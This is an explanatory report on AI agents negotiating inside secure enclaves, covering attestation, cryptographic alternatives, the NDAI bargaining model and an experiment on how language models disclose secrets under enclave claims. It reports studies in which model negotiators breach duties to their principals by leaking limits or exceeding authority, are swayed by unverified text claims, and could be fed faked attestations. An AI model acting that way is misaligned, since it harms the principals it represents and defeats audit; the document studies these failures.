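# Confidential AI negotiation in secure enclaves and the auditing of the resulting agreements

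## Why agents would negotiate in secret, and what an auditor would want to know

Confidential AI negotiation is bargaining between AI agents that is hidden from everyone else, often including the people the agents act for. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that can send messages, make offers and accept terms. The person or organisation it negotiates for is its principal. Some designs hold the talks inside protected hardware, while others rely on cryptography. Several add conditional deletion, meaning that if the agents reach no deal, the system destroys the transcript and whatever either side disclosed.

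Agents already trade for people in small ways. For *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a classified-ads marketplace among its San Francisco employees for one week, with agents representing both buyers and sellers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports 186 transactions worth just over $4,000 in total. Sales of that size hardly need secrecy, but dealings between companies often do. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a procurement agent that needs its company's price limits, stock levels and strategy to bargain well, but must keep them from suppliers. A filter checks each of the agent's outgoing messages against company policy. This can work when the secret is only background to the deal, but it is much less useful when the secret itself is for sale.

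### The disclosure paradox

Suppose an inventor discovers that a cheap metal withstands high heat, and asks an investor for money to exploit the discovery. The investor wants to know which metal it is before paying, since many such claims turn out to be worthless. But once the inventor names the metal, the investor can buy some and exploit the discovery alone. Economists call this the disclosure paradox. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave its classic statement: a purchaser cannot know what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Arrow noted that a buyer who cannot inspect the information may base his offer on the average value of similar information in the past. Such an offer is too low for the best inventions, so their owners have a reason not to offer them for sale.

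A patent lets the inventor of the heat-resistant metal reveal it and sue anyone who uses it without permission. Arrow, whose example this is, thought such legal protection could only ever be partial. The law might make every user of the metal pay, but a rival who hears of the discovery and starts testing chemically related metals is using the discovery too, and charging for that would require unimaginably complex patent law. Patents also tend to come late. Hellmann and Perotti (2011), in *The Circulation of Ideas in Firms and Markets*, study ideas that are still too vague to patent and need someone else's expertise to complete them. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, add that a patent requires publication, which helps competitors design around it.

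The other familiar remedy is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), in which the listener promises not to use or pass on what they hear. But venture capitalists, academic researchers and Hollywood producers routinely refuse to sign, according to Hellmann and Perotti, and their model of idea exchange always has an equilibrium in which nobody signs, however little the contract costs to draft. Sellers also often waive their confidentiality rights, as Anton and Yao (2008) observe in *Attracting Skeptical Buyers*. A signed NDA still has to be enforced. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) point out in *NDAI* that the injured party must detect the misuse, gather evidence, go to court and demonstrate harm. In principle, detecting misuse means watching every use anyone might make of the information.

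Data on how NDAs perform are scarce because the contracts are private. Gius, Kapacinskaite and Mare (2026), in *Markets for Acquisitions on Digital Platforms*, obtained some from Flippa, an online marketplace for websites and other digital businesses, where sellers can require an NDA before buyers see detailed accounts. In a sample of about 84,000 listings, 51.4% of those without an NDA sold, compared with 29.4% of those with one. Much of the gap arises because the businesses with NDAs were older and larger, which makes a business harder to sell anyway. Adjusting for this and for market conditions leaves a gap of 7.7 percentage points. About two thirds of the remaining gap is associated with NDA sellers' preference for fixed prices over auctions, and when they did hold auctions, they drew about six fewer bids. These are correlations, and sellers who choose NDAs may differ from other sellers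 in unmeasured ways.

The same data show that NDAs do some good, since sellers who used them disclosed more detail and got higher prices when they found a buyer. After Flippa introduced standard templates in October 2021 and later automated approval for screened buyers, the share of listings with an NDA rose from 1.08% to 5.12%, which suggests that some sellers had wanted protection but found it too much trouble. Sellers also trade ideas without any contract, by disclosing them in stages or relying on their reputations. Sealed hardware therefore has to improve on methods that already work some of the time.

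### What an enclave does and what attestation proves

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. The inventor and the investor could each send an agent into one. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure, which for this negotiation would run as follows.

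1. Both sides agree on a program to host the talks and inspect its source code. Each builds the program and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever any part of the program changes.
2. The operator of the machine loads the program into an enclave, and the processor computes the hash of what it has loaded. Engineers call this value the measurement.
3. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurement, a fresh random number from the party asking, and the enclave's encryption key. This signed document is the attestation. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old one, and the key ties it to the current connection.
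4. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with its own hash.
5. If everything matches, each side sends its secrets in encrypted form, so that only the enclave can read them.

The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference description of such checks, separates three roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party decides whether to deal with the machine. A bank's computer, for instance, might be a relying party that rejects transactions with any system that has not been shown to be in a good state. An investor could be both verifier and relying party. So could a regulator, provided somebody supplies the attestation and the code behind it.

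Xie and colleagues write that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's answers, inside an Amazon enclave and tested whether the attestation check would detect tampering. They altered the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the attestation in a hundred and the agent's answer in another hundred, and the check detected every change. Yet one of the guardrails they used caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test, and the attestation for a flawless guardrail would have differed only in the fingerprint.

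For a negotiation, this leaves at least three gaps. One is the quality of the program, because an agent can run exactly as written and still accept a terrible price. If its owner keeps the code private, outsiders know even less, since a verifier must know which code the fingerprint stands for, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. The survey suggests having a language model inspect the private code inside an enclave and tie its verdict to the code's hash, but outsiders then have to trust that model.

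Another gap is that the inputs may be false. If the inventor made up the heat test results, the enclave will still process them faithfully. Jin and colleagues' scheme ties each attestation to the exact input and output, which establishes what went into the program but not whether it was true.

An attestation also cannot rule out a deal made elsewhere. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026), which presents a bargaining system with built-in audit trails, concedes that parties can collude offline and use their agents to generate a record that looks legitimate.

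All of this also assumes sound hardware. The strength of the evidence depends partly on trust in the manufacturer, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes, and researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by physical and other indirect means. An attestation can show that a program with an instruction to delete a secret was running. To conclude that no copy survives, an auditor would also need to believe that the program had no other way to release the secret and that the enclave's isolation held.

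### Three cryptographic tools

Some proposals use cryptography instead of secure hardware, and others combine the two. A commitment is a published value that fixes a hidden message, so that its author can't change the message and others can check it later. Suppose the investor decides on a top price p before the talks. The investor picks a long random string s, computes the hash c = H(p, s) and publishes c. After the talks, the investor reveals p and s, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the price hasn't changed. Without the random string, the inventor could hash every plausible price and look for a match with c.

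A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. If a rule forbids the investor to offer more than $10 million, such a proof could show that the committed price is within the cap without revealing the price. Stephenson and colleagues explain that this is a poor substitute for letting a buyer inspect an invention, because the buyer learns only about the properties they thought to ask about. For example, a seller might prove that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, and a buyer expecting a forklift could receive an elephant because they didn't ask whether the product needed feeding. An auditor checking compliance with a known rule is better placed than that buyer because the rule already names the property to prove.

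Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Suppose three firms want to know their combined research budget. A firm that spends 40 splits the figure into random pieces that add up to it, such as 11, 52 and −23, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others. The other two firms do the same. Each firm then adds up the three pieces it holds and announces the sum, and these sums add up to the combined budget. (Real protocols use arithmetic in which each piece on its own looks completely random.) The method needs no special processor, but the participants must not pool their pieces. Stephenson and colleagues treat such collusion as a strategic problem that the mathematics does not remove.

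### Who would ask, and about what

Four kinds of outsider may want to examine a sealed negotiation. The first is the principal, who usually does not see its agent bargain inside the enclave. A regulator might suspect that the agents of two competing firms used the talks to fix prices. A court might need evidence in a dispute between the parties. An affected third party, such as a rival bidder or a customer who ends up paying more, may also want to investigate. A principal can set conditions before the talks begin, a court can usually act only afterwards, and a third party may never learn that the talks took place. External auditability is the ability of any such outsider to check the terms agreed or how the agents reached them.

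The terms of the agreement are the easiest thing for an auditor to establish. A successful negotiation produces a document, and if the enclave publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, nobody can later pass off a different version as the original. But a regulator or a third party still needs someone to hand over the document.

It is harder to tell whether the agents followed their instructions and the law, because the final terms can look ordinary. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 openly downloadable language models as negotiators for simulated consumers and checked the complete log of every episode. In 48% of the agreements the models reached, they breached a duty to the principal at least once, for example by accepting terms that required the principal's approval or revealing the worst price the principal would take. A simple rule-based agent normally captured 70% of the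 available gain, but captured none after Liu added one sentence stating its limit. These figures are a poor guide to the strongest systems, because Liu's scripted opponent exploited such slips more aggressively than current language models tend to, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. Whatever the exact rate, an auditor faces the same difficulty, because a leaked limit appears in the messages but not in the contract. An enclave does not prevent the leak, since the other side's agent is inside it too.

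An auditor would also want to know about talks that failed, because they can still matter to others. Two competitors might exchange price plans during merger talks and then walk away, or a lender's agent might turn down one group of applicants more often than another. Outsiders know little about failed talks even when humans negotiate. Gius and colleagues remark that confidential transactions and unsuccessful ones typically go unrecorded.

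Finally, an outsider may ask whether the parties also made a hidden agreement. Even a complete transcript from the enclave cannot settle that, for the reason the *Device-Native* paper gives. An investigator would have to look at what the parties did afterwards, or at their communications elsewhere.

Conditional deletion bears most directly on the agents' conduct and on failed talks. It is meant to make the inventor willing to speak. Schlegel and Sun observe that a person cannot verifiably forget. An ordinary program might keep a hidden copy, but an enclave that erases the session gives the inventor reason to believe that the investor leaves with nothing. A surviving transcript weakens that reason because it contains the secret and someone may one day be able to open it.

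But suppose the talks fail, and a year later the investor starts selling parts made of the same metal. The inventor alleges theft, and the investor answers that its own laboratory made the discovery. If the parties kept the attestation, it could support the investor by showing that the program had no instruction to release anything without a deal. It could not show what the inventor's agent disclosed or how the investor's agent replied. The system destroyed the record of that exchange to protect the inventor, but in some disputes the law may have required the parties to keep it.

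## An agreement that deletes the secret if no deal is reached: the NDAI model

An inventor has reason to accept losing that record only if sealed talks lead to better bargains. Stephenson and colleagues argued in February 2025 that they do, using a game-theoretic model of an inventor and an investor. They call the arrangement an NDAI agreement, combining "NDA" and "AI". Two agents bargain in an enclave, and the enclave's program, rather than a court, stops the investor from using the invention without paying. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) calls such an enclave an NDAI zone. The principals receive the final agreement if their agents reach one, and nothing if they don't.

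### Why the inventor stays silent without an enclave

In the model, an invention has a value ω (omega) between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the inventor knows it. An inventor who develops the invention alone earns a fraction α₀ of this value. Economists call this payoff, α₀ω, the inventor's outside option. The investor has an outside option of 0 and will not invest in an invention it hasn't seen.

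The inventor may disclose all or part of the invention. If the disclosed part is worth x, the investor gets x by using it without paying and only x − P by paying a price P, so the investor never pays. The inventor foresees that disclosure would leave them with only α₀(ω − x), so they disclose nothing and earn α₀ω, and the investor earns 0. With α₀ = 0.5 and ω = 0.8, an invention that could have produced 0.8 produces 0.4.

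Inventors may do better in practice than the NDAI baseline of complete silence. *Expropriation and Inventions* (Anton and Yao, 1994) studied the sale of a valuable, easily copied invention that no property right protects, and found that even an inventor with little wealth can expect to capture a sizable share of the returns. The NDAI baseline has only one investor, so the inventor can't apply pressure by turning to a competitor. The enclave's advantage over the methods inventors already use is probably smaller than its advantage over complete silence.

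### Five steps and a price

The NDAI protocol has five steps.

1. The inventor learns the value ω, and the investor doesn't.
2. Each side decides whether to send an agent into the enclave. If either refuses, both are back in the game without one.
3. The investor gives its agent a budget. The inventor gives their agent the invention, or as much of it as the enclave can safely protect.
4. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and the two bargain over how to divide its value. The investor's agent then offers a payment within its budget or leaves. The inventor's agent checks the offer against the agreed division and either accepts or leaves.
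5. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either agent leaves, or an agreed time runs out, the enclave deletes the session.

For the bargaining in step 4, the model uses the Nash solution, a standard formula that picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. If the inventor receives u and the investor keeps the rest, this product is

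(u − α₀ω) × (ω − u).

The two gains always add up to (1 − α₀)ω, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each side therefore gains (1 − α₀)ω/2. Adding the inventor's outside option gives the inventor a share θ (theta) of the invention's value, where

θ = (1 + α₀)/2.

The investor pays the price θω and keeps (1 − θ)ω.

For the invention worth 0.8, with α₀ = 0.5, the share θ is 0.75 and the price is 0.6. The inventor gets 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the investor gets 0.2 instead of nothing. (An outsider who learned the price and knew θ could work out ω, so even a sealed deal can give something away.)

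The paper's Theorem 1 states the general result. If both agents pursue their principals' interests perfectly and the enclave is secure enough for an invention of this value, the only equilibrium is full disclosure and a sale at θω, and both sides are strictly better off than without the enclave. This result requires α₀ to be below 1. When α₀ = 1, which the model also allows, the inventor doesn't need an investor and there is no gain to divide.

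The proof is short because the enclave prevents the investor from taking the invention without paying. The inventor therefore earns more by disclosing more and has no financial reason to withhold anything.

The result also depends on the investor's agent being able to assess an invention's performance well enough, a condition that Stephenson and colleagues state in a footnote. The paper opens with John Harrison, the eighteenth-century clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea and then struggled for decades to collect his reward. In its retelling, Harrison's agent shows the clock to the king's agent inside an enclave, where the king's agent could study the drawings but could not test the clock at sea.

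The model also assumes that no inventor can disclose more value than their invention has, which excludes an inventor who makes up the heat test results. The theorem therefore covers theft by the investor but not fraud by the inventor, which the investor's agent still has to deal with.

### How valuable a secret can be

Enclaves are imperfect, and the temptation to break into one grows with the value of the secret it holds. Stephenson and colleagues therefore suggest using a threshold scheme to split the secret among enclaves that belong to different companies. Each of n providers holds an encrypted piece. Any k of them can reconstruct the secret, but fewer than k learn nothing useful, so stealing it requires k providers to conspire.

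Let q be the probability that someone detects the conspiracy, and C the penalty that each conspirator then suffers. If they divide the loot equally, each expects to gain (1 − q)ω/k and to lose qC. The theft doesn't pay as long as

(1 − q)ω/k ≤ qC, which means ω ≤ kqC/(1 − q).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the security limit Φ (phi). An inventor whose secret is worth more than Φ discloses only a part worth Φ. If Φ were 0.4 in the example above, the inventor would sell half of the invention for 0.3 and earn 0.2 by developing the other half alone. The total of 0.5 is more than the 0.4 available without an enclave and less than the 0.6 from a complete sale. Partial disclosure only works for an invention that can be divided, so it would not help the inventor of the heat-resistant metal, whose secret is the metal's name.

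The detection probability q depends on p, the probability of detecting a breach at one provider, and on an exponent γ (gamma) that describes how conspicuous large conspiracies are:

q = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^γ).

A conspiracy of three has three independent chances of being detected when γ = 1. Setting γ = 2 raises that to nine, on the theory that a plot with more participants can be exposed in more ways.

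Stephenson and colleagues estimate the limit for five providers, a threshold of three, p = 0.005 and γ = 2. Then q = 1 − 0.995⁹, or about 0.044, and the limit is 0.138C. To estimate C, they suppose that a provider caught stealing would lose all future profit from its enclave business. With a forecast of $15 billion in annual revenue for the whole market, a 25% profit margin and a 10% discount rate, the present value of that profit is $37.5 billion across the market, or $7.5 billion for each provider. The five providers can then protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion.

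The paper calls these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the limit depends heavily on them. It offers no data for p, the probability of detecting a breach. If p were 0.001 instead of 0.005, the limit would fall to about $0.2 billion. If p stayed at 0.005 but large conspiracies were no more conspicuous than separate thefts (γ = 1), the limit would be about $0.34 billion. A single provider with the same p and C could protect only about $38 million, so most of the estimated protection comes from the assumption that several companies would find it hard to conspire unnoticed.

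The calculation can be repeated with the final formula in the paper's appendix, which is correct despite an error in an intermediate step. Equation 3 in the main text is inconsistent. It starts from an inequality in which the probability of detecting k colluding providers is pᵏ. That probability shrinks as more providers collude, and with the figures above it would limit the secret's value to less than $3,000. But the equation ends with a formula that fits a detection probability of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is the γ = 1 case.

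The estimate also considers only one kind of thief, a provider with a $7.5 billion business to lose. A foreign intelligence service or a dishonest technician has little to lose, and physical access to the server may be enough for them. Researchers have compromised Intel and AMD enclaves by reading a server's memory traffic with a low-cost device, in an attack that Flashbots, a blockchain research company, lists as TEE.fail. Stephenson and colleagues recommend extra safeguards against physical access, but their formula has no term for such attackers.

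Providers would also hold more than one secret at a time. Ten inventions worth $200 million each are individually far below the $1 billion limit, but together they are worth $2 billion, and conspirators who broke into the enclaves once might take them all. Prompt deletion reduces this risk by limiting how many secrets are exposed at any moment.

### When the agents make mistakes

Theorem 1 assumes perfect agents, and the paper then relaxes this assumption. The inventor's agent may fail to disclose part of the invention. This lowers the price, but the inventor keeps the undisclosed part and ends up no worse off than without the enclave. Mistakes by the investor's agent can do more harm. Instead of the intended offer θω, it offers θω + e, where e is a random error uniformly distributed between −E and E.

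Two safeguards limit the damage. The inventor's agent rejects any offer below its acceptance threshold of θω, and the investor's agent can't pay more than its budget cap. The main text sets this cap at ω, or at Φ if that is lower, but the investor doesn't know ω when it fixes the budget. The appendix instead uses θ, the correct price for the best possible invention (ω = 1), which the investor can calculate in advance.

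With these safeguards, any negative error in the formal model, however small, takes the offer below the threshold, so half of all deals fail and half of the expected gains disappear. In the running example, the inventor's agent would turn down an offer of 0.59 and leave the inventor with 0.4. The model's result is less favourable than the abstract's claim that the safeguards "suffice to preserve most of the efficiency gains".

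An investor's agent can compensate for small errors by aiming slightly too high. If the errors never exceed 0.02, an agent that aims for θω + 0.02 never falls below the threshold, and the investor pays at most 0.02 extra on average. The paper examines such a markup for the largest error range it considers, E = 2θ, and finds that a small markup is worthwhile only if θ is below 1/2. But under the model's own formula, θ = (1 + α₀)/2, θ is always above 1/2.

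At this largest range, the investor's average payoff works out as follows.

- Without errors, the investor would keep (1 − θ)ω. Since ω averages 1/2, this comes to (1 − θ)/2 on average. Half of the deals fail, which leaves (1 − θ)/4.
- In the deals that succeed, the error lies between 0 and 2θ, and the investor overpays by that amount unless it reaches the cap first. The distance from the correct price to the cap is θ − θω, which lies between 0 and θ and averages θ/2.
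- Half of these errors are larger than θ and always reach the cap, so the average overpayment among them is θ/2.
- For the other half, the overpayment is the smaller of two independent amounts, the error and the distance to the cap, each spread evenly between 0 and θ. The smaller of two such amounts averages θ/3.
- The average overpayment in a successful deal is therefore 5θ/12. Since only half of the negotiations succeed, it costs the investor 5θ/24 per negotiation.

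Subtracting this from (1 − θ)/4 gives (6 − 11θ)/24, as Stephenson and colleagues also find by integration. This difference is positive only if θ is below 6/11, or about 0.545. They conclude that an investor can tolerate errors slightly larger than the value of the invention, even with the smaller share of the surplus.

However, θ depends on the inventor's outside option, α₀. It is below 6/11 only if α₀ is below 1/11, meaning the inventor could realise less than one eleventh of the invention's value alone. With α₀ = 0.5, an investor with such an erratic agent would lose about 0.09 per negotiation and should not take part.

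When α₀ is that low, the investor may not need precise bargaining. If α₀ is 0.05 and inventors accept any price above what they could earn alone, a flat price of 0.05 would satisfy all of them and buy inventions worth 0.5 on average. Stephenson and colleagues similarly remark that "much simpler mechanisms would suffice" for errors beyond their range.

The same method gives the largest error range E at which the investor still breaks even.

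| Outside option α₀ | Inventor's share θ | Break-even E without a cap | Break-even E with a cap of θ | Investor's payoff at E = 2θ, with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.48 | none within the model's range | +0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.29 | −0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.16 |

The paper plots the case θ = 0.6, where the cap raises the tolerable error by half, but this is close to the most favourable case. The cap adds little at α₀ = 0.5 and almost nothing at α₀ = 0.8, where the investor keeps only a tenth of the value and so loses money on quite small overpayments. The mechanism does survive moderate errors, as the paper claims, but the size of error it tolerates depends on how much the inventor needs the investor.

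All these figures rest on the assumption that errors are accidental. An opponent could also cause them deliberately, as in Liu's experiment, where a scripted opponent took the whole gain from an agent that had revealed its limit. If the inventor's agent could always talk the investor's agent into spending its full budget, the investor would pay θ for inventions worth 1/2 on average and lose α₀/2 per negotiation. The cap would limit this loss, but the inventor's agent would also learn from it how much it could get. Stephenson and colleagues note a related limitation, that errors may grow with the complexity of the invention. Agents may also misjudge the enclave itself. Bottazzi and Park found that three of ten language models disclosed less after a check reported that the enclave was genuine.

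### Why not cryptography alone?

An enclave requires trust in a chip maker, which cryptography might avoid. The paper's appendix considers several alternatives, starting with zero-knowledge proofs. With these, a buyer can ask for proof of the wrong properties and, for example, receive an elephant when it expected a forklift. To avoid this, the buyer must ask many questions, each requiring another proof. An agent that can see the elephant knows immediately to ask about food. A buyer that did obtain proofs of every property that matters might learn the secret in the process.

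A proof can also harm the seller by revealing that something is possible. The Manhattan Project kept secret both its methods for enriching uranium and the fact that they worked at scale. Stephenson and colleagues point out that news of a controlled chain reaction would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends. Similarly, an investor who saw a proof that some cheap metal withstands great heat would learn that a search is worth paying for, even if the proof didn't identify the metal. An enclave can keep this fact from an investor who leaves without a deal, but only if the inventor didn't have to reveal it to get the investor to negotiate.

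Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Stephenson and colleagues treat it mainly as a way for a buyer to query an encrypted invention, and raise the same objection as for proofs. The objection would be much weaker if an entire AI agent could run under encryption, because the agent could then examine the whole invention. Small models can now run this way, but slowly. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a model with eight billion parameters on an encrypted input of 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph. One pass through the model took 366 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, about 4.5 times faster than an earlier method they adapted for comparison. A negotiation would need many such passes, and each would take longer with a more capable model. Their system also gives the decryption key to a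 single client, whereas an inventor and an investor would need an arrangement in which neither alone could decrypt the other's secrets.

Stephenson and colleagues regard secure multi-party computation as a complement to the hardware, and already use the idea when they split a secret among several enclaves. They worry that participants might collude, or might threaten to block the result unless they get a share of the deal. Fan and colleagues explain that running a language model with secure multi-party computation also requires the participants to exchange large amounts of intermediate data over many rounds.

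The closest mathematical substitute for an enclave would be indistinguishability obfuscation. It scrambles programs so that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which one a scrambled version came from. In principle, the two agents could bargain inside a scrambled program and reveal only whether they had agreed. However, the program keeps no record of earlier runs, so an investor with a copy could presumably repeat the talks with one budget after another. The paper suggests using a blockchain to keep that record, but in 2025 it called obfuscation largely theoretical, which is still a fair description. The roadmap for PSE's *Machina iO*, a project to make obfuscation practical, is marked 10% complete. Its goals for 2026 include obfuscation at a scale of 64 bits or more, about the size of eight letters of text.

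Zero-knowledge proofs have improved the most since the paper appeared. They can now show that a particular language model produced a particular answer, which is part of what attestation does. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking language model output, cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove each token from a seven-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces a much faster system, FlashProve. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that its proofs take around 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read its input.

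An auditor might prefer such a proof to an attestation because, as Song notes, an attestation shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware. With a proof, the auditor could confirm that the agreed model conducted the negotiation even if the hardware were flawed. But the operator who runs the model and produces the proof still sees the inventor's secret, and the proof does not show that the operator later erased it. A negotiation that depends on deletion would still need an enclave or some form of encrypted computation.

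### A model with two parties

The paper ends by suggesting that governments certify security standards for enclaves, fund research to improve them, or pay for shared enclaves where laboratories and companies can meet. Stephenson and colleagues also want clearer rules on who is liable when an agent misbehaves or data leaks. They give no role to an auditor. Only the inventor and the investor have anything to gain or lose in the model, and the theorem would apply equally if the "invention" were a customer list that an employee had stolen.

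The liability rules they propose would need evidence, and the protocol destroys much of it. When an agent overpays, its principal at least sees the price. But when the inventor's agent wrongly rejects a good offer, the negotiation fails and step 5 deletes everything, including the offer. The inventor can't tell whether the investor offered too little or the agent made a mistake. In the model with errors, this would happen in half of all negotiations. Schlegel and Sun (Sun also co-wrote the NDAI paper) acknowledge that NDAI agreements still face problems in ensuring compliance and preventing leaks.

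The theorem requires only that an investor who walks away cannot use the invention, so the talks need not be secret from everyone. If an outsider kept a record that the investor could never open, the investor would have the same choices as before, and the price would still be θω. But the record would be another copy of the secret, and it would remain at risk long after the talks ended. By the paper's reasoning about providers, whoever kept the record would need to lose more from being caught than they could gain by selling it.

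## Do language models trust the enclave? The NDAI zone experiment and first attempts to build

Stephenson and colleagues predict that an inventor's agent will disclose fully if it knows its enclave is secure. A language model can't check this directly, because it runs identically on an ordinary server and in an enclave. It can judge its surroundings only from the text it receives, and anyone can write that a conversation is taking place in an enclave. In March 2026, Bottazzi and Park measured how changing this text affects how much language models disclose.

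### Fewer alliances in a board game

Two earlier projects led the researchers to the question. One was a prototype app that judged whether two people were compatible and revealed the relevant parts of their private profiles only if they were. They tried to turn it into a benchmark, but the profiles varied too much in structure and sensitivity to score consistently.

Bottazzi and Park then tried Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers compete for the continent. The game involves no chance, and success depends heavily on negotiation. They adapted AI Diplomacy, a version described by the publication Every in which a language model plays each power. The secrets were the players' intentions and planned moves. Some games used ordinary negotiation, while others gave players an NDAI zone, with a formal pact counting as the deal. Bottazzi and Park expected the zone to produce more and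 stronger alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones, sent fewer messages and played more selfishly.

The researchers hypothesize that the models could not reliably tell a protected conversation from an unprotected one, and so made little use of the protection. They give no figures for the comparison, and other explanations are possible. Diplomacy players often build trust through small exchanges that never lead to a formal pact. A zone that erases such exchanges could weaken alliances even among players who trusted it completely. Researchers could test the hypothesis by checking whether the models that respond most strongly to evidence of an enclave also form the most alliances inside one.

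### Two thousand replies to a buyer

In the main experiment, a language model played the seller's agent. It received a summary of the NDAI paper and an instruction to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks. A buyer's agent then asked for the full technical details of an invention, and the model wrote one reply. Bottazzi and Park compared four scenarios.

1. **No enclave.** They told the model that it was not in an enclave and that others might keep, observe or leak its messages.
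2. **Claim only.** They told the model that it was in an enclave that would erase the messages if there was no deal.
3. **Passing attestation.** They made the same claim and required the model to call a tool that checks the attestation. The tool returned a valid result.
4. **Failing attestation.** The prompt was the same as in the third scenario, but the tool reported a failure.

Ten models each sold ten inventions in every scenario, with five runs per combination, for a planned 2,000 runs. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, compared each reply with a list of the invention's proprietary details. It scored each component of the invention from 0, if the seller didn't mention it, to 1, if the seller gave away every detail. A component scored 0.2 if the seller named only the general approach. The disclosure score is the average over all components.

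Across the ten models, the mean score was 0.303 with no enclave, 0.445 with an unsupported claim of one, 0.468 with a passing attestation and 0.091 with a failing one. The claim alone therefore raised disclosure much more than adding a passing attestation did, and the researchers call the models "partially gullible". The no-enclave prompt explicitly warned about leaks, which may account for part of the claim's effect, and the experiment had no neutral prompt for comparison.

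After a failed check, the models disclosed even less than when they were openly told that they had no protection. This is reasonable, because a failed check may mean that the promise of an enclave was a lie.

Models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The last column of the table is an index of how strongly a model relies on a passing attestation.

| Model | No enclave | Claim only | Passing attestation | Failing attestation | Index |
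|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
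| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 | −0.41 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.75 |

Compared with the bare claim, a passing attestation raised disclosure in seven models and lowered it in three. Disclosure rose by 0.403 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell by 0.531 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for most of the decreases. Without those two, the average would have risen from 0.39 to 0.54.

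### The Attestation Reliance Index

The index compares two changes in a model's mean score. The claim effect, CE, is the change from no enclave to a bare claim. The attestation effect, AE, is the further change when the check passes. The index is

ARI = AE / (|CE| + |AE|).

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, CE is 0.237 − 0.184 = 0.053 and AE is 0.640 − 0.237 = 0.403. The index is 0.403 / (0.053 + 0.403), or about 0.88, so most of the model's response came from the attestation. A value near 0 means the claim had already produced nearly all of the response, as with GPT-5.2. A negative value means the model disclosed less after the check passed, as with GPT-4o, which has a CE of 0.121, an AE of −0.531 and an index of −0.81.

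Because the index is a ratio, it doesn't measure how much a model discloses. Grok 3 has the highest index, 0.97, but a passing attestation raised its disclosure score by only about 0.1, to 0.28. GPT-5.2 has an index of 0.09 and disclosed almost everything. An inventor would want a seller's agent that discloses in a genuine enclave and withholds elsewhere. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to this, with disclosure scores of 0.79 after a passing check and 0.07 after a failing one, although its index is near the middle of the range.

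Bottazzi and Park describe GPT-4o as "attestation-averse" and conclude that current models "cannot reliably verify safety", but their data support a milder reading. Compared with the bare-claim scenario, the passing-attestation scenario adds both evidence and an instruction to run a security check and take the result into account. That instruction may itself make some models cautious. The passing and failing scenarios have identical prompts and differ only in the tool's answer, and all ten models disclosed more after a pass. Even GPT-4o scored 0.219 after a pass and 0.009 after a failure. The models can apparently distinguish a pass from a failure, but for some of them a pass doesn't offset the effect of being told to check.

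GPT-4o's median score after a passing check was 0, so in at least half of its replies it disclosed nothing. Caution is one possible reason. Another is that the model sometimes reported the check's result and stopped before describing the invention. The judge would score both kinds of reply as 0.

### How well disclosure measures trust

The experiment used no real enclave, and the attestation results were invented text. The researchers argue that this matters little because a model in a real enclave would also receive only text. The argument is sound for their question of how models respond to evidence. But because the model receives only text, a dishonest host who can fake the claim can also fake the tool's answer.

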